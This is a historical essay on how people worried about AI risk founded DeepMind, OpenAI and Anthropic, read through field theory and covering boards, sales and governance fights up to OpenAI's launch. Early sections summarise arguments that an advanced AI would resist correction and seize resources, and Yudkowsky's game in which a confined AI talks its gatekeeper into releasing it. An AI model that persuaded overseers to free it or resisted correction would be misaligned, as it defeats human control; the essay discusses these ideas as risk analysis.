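# How people worried about AI risk founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and what became of their challenge

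## The people who worried about AI, and the terms of field theory

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, which are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their time. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015. A group of former OpenAI employees led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies have worked towards what most people in the business call artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can do, though definitions vary.

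Some of these founders also believed that AI might kill everyone. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By 2026 the companies were much bigger, and VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported the same fear inside Anthropic, days after Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned that AI was speeding into an uncontrollable phase. Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent.

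Researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have denied that warnings about AI ending the world are a way to advertise how powerful it is. They did so in video statements for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, a Reuters report in The Standard. According to the same report, Anthropic plans to warn buyers of its shares of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because lawyers put every conceivable risk into such documents. Altman's post is better evidence because he wrote it when he had no AI model to sell.

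The puzzle is why people who believed this built the technology themselves, and what happened to their criticism of the industry once their own companies led it.

### The circle around 2010

The worry came from a small circle with few institutions or donors. Its oldest organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was the circle's word for a point at which machines smarter than people drive technical progress too fast for anyone to foresee the result. From 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose in its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The people who feared self-improving AI therefore meant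 to build it themselves, a decade before DeepMind. The institute changed the wording in 2007 and moved towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI that others might make.

Several people developed the reasoning behind the fear over four decades. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at intellectual work could design a still better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it stayed docile. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the standard example of how docility might fail. His imaginary AI has the single goal of making paperclips and, without malice, turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, added in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would come to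 protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. Together, these arguments imply that an advanced AI with slightly wrong aims would resist correction and take what people need to live.

Yudkowsky used a game to challenge the obvious reply that the machine could be kept locked up. He played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines Wiki lists three rounds, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out each time. Three games prove very little about real machines, but they made the reply harder to defend.

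By then the circle had a research institute at Oxford and a readership online. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, opened in 2005. In late 2006 Yudkowsky began to write for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. His posts there led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument about AI took place.

The circle met outsiders at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people at the fourth one, in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498 and the speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing. Many of those present were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and the other limits of the body. According to the list of talks on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the 2010 Summit in San Francisco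 included both a lecture on mice that regrow tissue and Legg's "Universal measures of intelligence". Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute summed up the mood in a line that appears at the top of Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*: you and everyone you love will either be "killed by robots" or "live forever". People who see only those two outcomes have much more reason to want AI built well than to want it never built.

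A panel at the 2009 Summit, which a writer for The New Atlantis watched, showed the same attitude. The panellists were asked when they had realised they wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky replied that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, said he had known when young that he wanted to be an entrepreneur and, when he learned of the Singularity, found it natural to join in and "save the world" too.

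The two key funders of this early scene were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. Forbes put Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute by 2009 at more than $100,000. The following year Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit; JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis, aged 34 and visibly nervous, walking to the podium. Thiel then invested about $2.25 million in their company, according to a New York Times figure cited by Business Insider. Tallinn invested later, and less, than people often assume. In a correction to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended with about 1 per cent. Within a year or so of the Forbes report, Thiel had invested perhaps twenty times as much in building AI as Forbes said he had given to the people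 who worried about it, though the sums are not strictly comparable because an investment can earn a return.

None of this made the circle important in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. In 2010 university groups and the research departments of large companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM dominated the subject. According to Neuron Makers, an anonymous online history, most of them built narrow tools to recognise faces or rank web pages, and serious people kept the phrase "general intelligence" out of business plans.

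### The argument for building it first

The founders of the three companies wrote at different times and distrusted one another, but a common argument runs through what they said:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever any one group decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely shape what happens afterwards.
3. Some builders would be much more careful than others.
4. So careful people should be at the front.

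Altman stated the first premise in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which came out in court and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people working on it would get startup-like pay. Altman was writing privately to a likely backer, so the email is decent evidence of what he thought, but it contains strikingly little argument. He gave one line to the claim that nobody could stop AI, which is a political claim about what governments and rival firms would do if pressed.

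The second premise relies on Good's intelligence explosion. If a machine can improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can catch up. This raises two fears about the winner, that it will lose control of its machine or that it will keep control and use the machine to rule everyone else. Musk expressed the second fear in a 2016 email, quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which he wrote that a win for DeepMind would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* reports that Altman was still naming both fears in September 2026. He described losing control of the future to AI, and one person or company using AI to impose a worldview on everyone else.

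Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, explains most clearly how people worried about AI came to be at the front of the race to build it. It concedes that the company is in a "peculiar position", developing a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, but calls this a "calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then for three years at Anthropic before resigning in 2026, was less sympathetic to this belief. Gamereactor reports him as writing that his colleagues think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves, which he called a "hubristic gamble".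 Hagy (2023) had already written in Fortune that Musk and Altman were racing each other because of their shared fear of extinction.

The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If the first premise is true, a worried researcher who stays out avoids blame but has no influence, and AGI arrives anyway. But the argument depends on assumptions it leaves out. Even if AGI is sure to come, a new company with money and talent could make it come sooner, and careful people may need that time. The second premise requires a lead that grows; if several companies stay within months of each other, being first gives little advantage. And the conclusion follows only if careful people remain careful once they have investors to pay back and competitors to beat.

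Another difficulty is who decides which builders are the careful ones. In practice, each founder has decided that their own side is. Altman used the argument against Google, and Anthropic uses it against unnamed developers. The next worried group that distrusts the present leaders can accept all the premises and conclude that the world needs one more laboratory.

### Fields, incumbents and challengers

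Sociologists have terms for newcomers who enter an arena to change it. This report uses those in Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam's *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011). A strategic action field, or field for short, is a social arena larger than a single person's dealings and smaller than a whole society. Its members, who may be individuals or organisations, know of one another and take one another into account when they act. They share an understanding of what the field is for, who has power in it and why, and what the rules are, though they may not think the arrangement fair.

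Who belongs to a field depends on what is at stake. Fligstein and McAdam use American colleges as an example. The United States has some 2,500 four-year colleges, and ordinarily they do not form one field, because each competes with the smaller set it regards as its peers. If Congress took up a bill to change the tax status of all of them, they would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

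Suppose one such set of peers contains two rich old colleges whose idea of a good education has become the standard one. They are the incumbents. They have disproportionate influence, and the field's purposes and rules tend to reflect their interests. A newer college, which believes that students learn by working and that lectures waste their time, is a challenger. It has little influence over the field but can usually state an alternative vision of it. The body that accredits colleges is a governance unit, which is part of the field rather than the state and oversees whether members follow the rules. Fligstein and McAdam do not expect such units to be neutral. *The Gist of It*, the first chapter of their later book *A Theory of Fields*, gives three ways in which governance units help incumbents. The units take over the work of running the field, make its rules look natural by collecting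 and standardising information about it, and build ties with allies in government whom the incumbents can call on in a crisis.

A field has reached a settlement when its members broadly agree on who holds which position and what the rules are. Settlement is a matter of degree. Members of a settled field still constantly jockey for position in small ways, and a young field may have no settlement at all. For example, Fligstein and McAdam count the American car industry between 1890 and 1920 as an emerging field, whose members had to take one another into account before they had agreed on any rules.

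In field theory, challengers conform most of the time, often grudgingly, and take what the system gives them while they wait for an opening. The newer college, for example, puts on lecture courses because it needs accreditation. Fligstein and McAdam compare the challengers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's safest choice leaves all of them worse off. The challengers would gain if the order fell, but each depends on it to survive, and one that attacks and fails risks retaliation from the incumbents. So they hold back until the incumbents look vulnerable. Until then, it is hard for outsiders to tell a college that is waiting for an opening from one that has come to like lectures, because both may offer the same timetable.

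Instead of attacking a challenger, incumbents can imitate it, merge with it or co-opt it, which means taking in the critics or their ideas in a way that reduces the threat. In a crisis, they may admit a challenger to the ruling coalition. Fligstein and McAdam class this as an adjustment, which changes the field without transforming it. They count a change as a transformation only if the balance of power is remade and a rival idea of the field becomes dominant.

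A field can contain smaller fields. An office is a field inside a division, the division competes for resources inside a firm, and the firm competes with other firms in a larger field. Fligstein and McAdam imagine the dean of an undistinguished medical school, on one campus of a state university, who wins public money for a cancer centre to raise his college's standing on that campus. The effects spread beyond the campus. A small cancer laboratory on another campus closes, the promised tax revenue never appears, the legislature cuts the other campuses' budgets, and one of their presidents loses his job.

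Someone can be an incumbent in one of these nested fields and a challenger in another. The head of the newer college's strongest department is an incumbent in its internal disputes over posts and money, even though the college remains a challenger among its peers. Conversely, a teacher who thinks lectures are a waste of time may share in all the advantages of a rich old college but lose every vote on its timetable.

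## DeepMind: safety promises inside Google, 2010 to 2023

DeepMind was the first company in which people worried about AI raised substantial money to build AGI. Its founders were also the first to learn how hard it is to bind a rich owner with safety promises. For about seven years after selling the company to Google, they tried to prevent Google from having sole control over what they built. They tried several governance commitments (boards, contracts, legal forms or written policies meant to hold a company to its safety purpose), but Google kept control throughout.

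### What the three founders believed

Shane Legg described the danger in detail before the company existed. On Halloween 2009 he lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote up the talk two days later. The last of Legg's 43 slides set out a scenario for the early 2020s:

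- Desktop computers would manage a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for "deep belief networks", a type of neural network.
- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and then gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. At that point a superintelligent machine might appear suddenly and behave unpredictably. Legg expected there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", so nobody would know how to make the machine safe.

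Wood thought researchers could switch from AGI to Friendly AI, but that this would be very hard to arrange because so many groups work independently. The other response he saw was to look for reasons to think AGI was further off, which he thought reckless. He did not consider starting a company to build AGI, as Legg did within a year. Legg was already interested in how to build it. The abstract for his March 2010 seminar in Oxford, Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), promised "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence".

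In 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg answered questions that a LessWrong member was sending to AI experts. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

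Legg was also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before they attempt AGI, and his answer gave his reason for building it anyway. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. This respectable argument justifies a company that studies AGI and its dangers together. But a LessWrong reader pointed out that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it, and that researchers could in principle study the possible designs and check which were safe before building any of them.

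Legg also warned that if the research community became alarmed late, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. His forecast for AGI has hardly changed since. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

Demis Hassabis had a different background, which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026) describes in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind told through Hassabis's life. As a boy Hassabis was one of the best chess players in the world for his age, and at about sixteen he wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. Most of what outsiders know about his thinking comes from Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours. According to passages from the book quoted in the LessWrong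 post *Book review*, Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", but he shared its assumption that a "singleton", meaning one AGI project with no serious rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, an idea he took partly from the Manhattan Project and partly from *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains in space to fight aliens.

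A single project can slow down when the work becomes dangerous, because no competitor is close behind, but everyone else has to trust whoever runs it. Elon Musk was attacking much the same idea when he complained about DeepMind's "one mind" philosophy.

Safety was not Hassabis's only motive, and perhaps not his main one. The LessWrong reviewer thinks he sees himself both as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein and as someone with a pivotal part to play in humanity's dealings with AI, and suspects that these ambitions compete for his time. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis talks about his lifelong fascination with what a computer can and cannot model, and what the answer would reveal about the nature of reality. Someone with that question would want to build AGI even if it posed no danger.

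Mallaby is nevertheless sure that Hassabis's concern is sincere. In a public interview about the book for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he traced it to a fairly religious upbringing. He also said that a friend once explained to Hassabis at a children's party how to develop AI, and Hassabis politely replied that it was a very good idea. That story mainly shows that Hassabis is polite. His efforts to get DeepMind out of Google's control are stronger evidence that he is worried about extinction, because they took years and he kept most of them private.

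Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was more interested in institutions. When he was a teenager, his parents separated and left the country, leaving him and his younger brother to fend for themselves. He dropped out of Oxford and set up a telephone helpline for distressed young Muslims. According to the LessWrong review, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, though the reviewer thinks he lacked the political skill to make it work.

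### The first money and the sale

Hassabis went to the 2010 Singularity Summit to find an investor. The journalist Hal Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis hesitated on stage before saying "AGI". He then met Peter Thiel and, knowing that Thiel had been a strong chess player, talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him home the next day to pitch the company. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's money bought half the company, a sum Mallaby thought ridiculously small. Hassabis had nobody else to ask, because few investors would back a company whose first product was more than a decade away.

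DeepMind's dependence on one investor became a problem when Thiel's partners began to ask where the product was. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. He thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and DeepMind needed more and more computers.

Three buyers were interested in DeepMind. Google's co-founder Larry Page, whose father had worked on early AI, wanted the company. Facebook offered more money, and Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg partly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, so Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand why AI mattered more.

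Musk was the third. He had told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis had replied that a hostile AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk put money into DeepMind and later tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power.

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or $658 million. According to Mallaby, DeepMind sold because it needed computing power. He thinks the sale was good for London, since Google went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research there, and he doubts that DeepMind could have raised enough money alone. The LessWrong reviewer is less sure, because OpenAI and Anthropic later managed, with difficulty, to raise enough as independent laboratories. But both took very large sums from bigger technology companies, so their example mostly shows that a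 laboratory can raise the money without selling itself outright.

Before the sale went through, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a report in the Economist's *1843* magazine, the agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board. Futurism took these safeguards to mean that if Hassabis built AGI, it might stay with him and his team instead of becoming a Google product.

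This was a remarkable concession for a buyer, but Google gave up very little in 2014, because the board would control AGI, which did not exist. Someone would first have to decide that AGI had been built, and since definitions vary, an owner with an interest in the answer could dispute any such claim. In the meantime Google owned DeepMind's shares, supplied its computers and paid its salaries, so DeepMind could have enforced the contract only by challenging the owner that funded it.

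### The board meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both had the knowledge and standing that the board needed to challenge Google.

They also had the means to start a competitor. In December Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Mallaby also writes that, to people who believed in a single project, the founding of OpenAI was like the biblical Fall.

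On 25 May 2015, three months before the meeting, Altman had already emailed Musk to ask whether someone other than Google should build AGI first. Musk therefore cannot have got the idea of a rival from DeepMind's presentation, although he may have learned something useful about how far ahead DeepMind was. In one way the email makes his behaviour look worse, because he sat on DeepMind's safety board after receiving a proposal for a competing laboratory.

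The failure exposed a weakness in the hope for a single AGI project, one that better-chosen board members would not have fixed. The safeguards from the sale bound only Google and DeepMind, not rich outsiders or researchers who wanted to work elsewhere. Google tried hard to keep Ilya Sutskever, one of its best AI scientists, but he left for OpenAI. A single group with the money and ability to hire a few such people could end DeepMind's position as the only serious AGI project.

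### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change who governed DeepMind. Google had just reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which also owned several more experimental businesses. It seemed possible for DeepMind to become a separate company under Alphabet or to leave altogether. The talks had the code name Project Mario.

Mallaby gives the fullest account of them. His book relies heavily on Hassabis, though he also spoke to about a hundred other people. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis did not like the chapter on his attempts to leave Google, which is some evidence that Hassabis did not shape it. In 2021, Wall Street Journal reporters had independently described the attempt and its failure, but the sums of money and the make-up of the proposed board come from Mallaby.

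The proposal was for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, each company would have needed two of the independents for a majority, so the right to choose the independents would have been the most valuable power. Even a board that sided with DeepMind would have had limited power over Alphabet, since it could forbid a use of the technology but could hardly make Alphabet keep paying for the research.

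By 2016 the talks had reached a term sheet, a short, usually non-binding document that lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. DeepMind was in a strong position that year. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in Seoul, in a match with a $1 million prize that drew huge attention. DeepMind's staff had made the company worth buying, and Google could not easily replace them if many left.

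Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google. Alphabet expected AI to run its search engine and other products, so it could not let DeepMind go as easily as a side project such as balloons or drones. DeepMind's founders had argued for years that AI would matter more than any other technology, and Google's managers had less reason to let the company leave if they believed this.

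Pichai, who ran Google day to day, had a commercial reason to keep DeepMind even if he did not share its founders' expectations about AGI. The LessWrong reviewer gathers from Mallaby's book that Pichai and Hassabis were at odds around 2017, and that Pichai sounded rather short-sighted about how far AI might go. The reviewer thinks Google's founders, the owners most likely to sympathise with Hassabis, had a better sense of this but took too little part in running the company to overrule Pichai.

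Hassabis also planned to raise $5 billion in outside money. Hoffman, whom Hassabis had blamed after the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion of it, more than Google had paid for DeepMind. At nearly a billion dollars a year, the $5 billion would have covered about five years of research, or less if costs kept rising. But Google owned DeepMind and did not have to sell it at any price.

The talks continued after Suleyman left DeepMind. He announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google, and he later went to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations for more autonomy were over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal's report. The founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups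 use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Instead, they got an ethics board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, to review DeepMind's research and its uses.

In field theory, that board is a governance unit of the sort Fligstein and McAdam would expect an incumbent to set up. It might still have been useful, because executives can refuse dangerous projects for good reasons, including fear of scandal. But the founders worried that Google itself might misuse or rush AGI, and a board of Google's own managers was weak protection against that.

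### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind remained somewhat independent of Google after 2021. It was based in London, eight time zones from headquarters, and chose much of its own research. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, in California, and the two labs did not get on.

DeepMind had used its freedom mostly for science. By 2020 its AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, which later won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Meanwhile, OpenAI was discovering that the same basic design of language model became far more capable with more data and computing power. Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated this effect in about 2019 and fell behind for a while.

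OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby visited Hassabis soon afterwards, and Hassabis told him that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In a Time interview from the same months, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, he compared some of his competitors to experimentalists who do not realise that they are holding dangerous material, and asked them to be more careful. He probably meant both remarks, since he thought the technology needed more caution but did not intend to lose to less cautious competitors.

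In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the purpose as keeping Google from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. This brought him closer to his old hope of gathering the best people into one team, because he now ran both of Google's leading laboratories and had far more computing power. But the team belonged to one company, which had formed it to catch up with a competitor. That left him little room to go slowly, which had been the point of a single project.

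Mallaby regards the merger as a great success. He said business schools teach that mergers of rival teams usually go badly, yet Google had overtaken OpenAI within two and a half years. The success gave Hassabis more standing inside Google than he had ever had. It also made DeepMind much harder to separate from Google, because DeepMind supplied the models behind Google's main products and could not easily threaten to leave.

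### Google DeepMind in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Google had lost its lead and was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that some people at the company said low morale was part of the reason. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

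On 5 August Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he would become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in 2012, took over DeepMind's daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". If he is right about AGI, he gave up daily control of the models shortly before the event he had long prepared for. People disagree about his real reason for stepping back (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). The late model and the departures suggest that he was under pressure, but they do not show that anyone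 pushed him out.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same week to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Dean said that outside Google his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar for most of a decade. Google agreed to Dean's departure and invested in his company, so it does not object to independence in every case. But Dean was starting something new, whereas Hassabis had wanted to take away a laboratory Google already owned.

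With the change of chief, Google moved control of its AI work from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved there the year before to be near Google's leaders, particularly co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of early retirement because he was unhappy with Google's progress since ChatGPT. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in Insider.gr's *Google*, the aim was to turn a scientific research culture into a product business. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that Google had also recently broken up the AlphaFold team.

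The change worked quickly by the standards Google set for it. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared Gemini finished and DeepMind no longer a leading laboratory, and some of the Gemini researchers hung the report by their desks as motivation. By the end of November Google had released four versions of Gemini 4, which competed with its rivals' best models. In Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero". In a fuller Arabic version of the interview, Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, he describes reaching AGI first as the company's fixed compass. He also acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on the leading language models.

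Google DeepMind is now an incumbent. Its parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Alphabet has also agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, one of its main competitors. It has paid $10 billion so far, and the rest depends on Anthropic's performance. Alphabet therefore stands to gain even if Anthropic overtakes Google DeepMind.

Kavukcuoglu attributes part of the recent progress to models that help improve their successors, an early form of the process that I. J. Good described in 1965. He says that Google will keep people in charge of this process because of the danger of losing control. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people, which looks for risks in new models, would leave DeepMind for Google's lobbying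 and public policy department. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and make those risks harder to spot, though in principle reviewers can judge a model more freely when they do not work for the people who built it.

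## OpenAI: from non-profit rival of Google to the maker of ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. It began as a non-profit with no shareholders and a policy of publishing its research. By 2022 it relied on Microsoft's money and kept its best models proprietary, and it had released ChatGPT, which made Google rush to respond.

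Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of stealing a charity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether they broke a promise to him. The founders' emails are unusually candid, but each side chose those that helped its case, and Altman wrote several of them to win over Musk, who was wealthy.

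### What the founders wanted

Musk answered Altman's email of 25 May 2015 within two hours, saying the idea was "probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman sent him a plan, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building owned by Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

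Fear of AGI recurs in these private messages. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws that would require OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, and he planned to mention the rule in researchers' contracts. He probably would not have worked out such details if the fear had been only for show.

Musk's fear of Google was more personal. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, describes a quarrel between him and Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk later called this "the last straw"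 and said OpenAI exists because of Page's attitude. But Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June 2015, so the 2013 date that his biographer Walter Isaacson gives for the quarrel fits his account better. The quarrel also does not explain why Altman wanted a laboratory.

The founders' wish to build AGI is harder to separate from their fears of AGI and of Google, since they thought building it was the answer to both. In the June plan, though, Altman suggested delaying a public letter about regulating AI, which he and Musk had been discussing, until the laboratory was running. Regulation might have slowed AGI and restrained Google, so either fear was a reason to release the letter at once. The delay is some evidence that Altman wanted to build AGI for other reasons too, although he may have thought the letter would carry more weight from someone with a laboratory.

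A reader commenting on the emails suspected that men like Musk and Altman want to do whatever is most important and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On that view, they would have found fault with whoever was ahead. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it before he backed a rival.

### The non-profit, open research and the Charter

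OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December 2015, calling itself a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Shareholders usually want products soon, but a laboratory without them can hold back a dangerous system or spend an extra year testing it. Altman applied the same reasoning to the staff. He wanted to give researchers stock in Y Combinator so that they could get rich without their wealth depending on what they built, and the founding team did receive some. Musk, who later went to court to defend the non-profit form, objected in 2015 that the stock muddied their incentives and said an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

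OpenAI's second safeguard was open research. It told its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. In answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman reasoned that if many AI systems had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This was the opposite of Hassabis's idea of a single project, in which safety would come from having no serious rival.

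An unnamed correspondent had already warned Musk that openness might increase the danger. The warning assumed that an unsafe AI is easier to build than a safe one, and that the first machine to reach human level would then improve itself very fast. In that case, publishing the research would help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples to build that machine first, and no other system would have time to catch up and act as a check. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted the point. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should see the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

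OpenAI did not hide this entirely. Brockman told *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, though he left out the point about recruitment. OpenAI's launch announcement had said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted that text the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording from OpenAI's website. The page now ends the sentence at "possible". The missing word, "safely", was the only limit the announcement had put on spreading AI widely, though an editor may have removed it only to tidy an awkward phrase.

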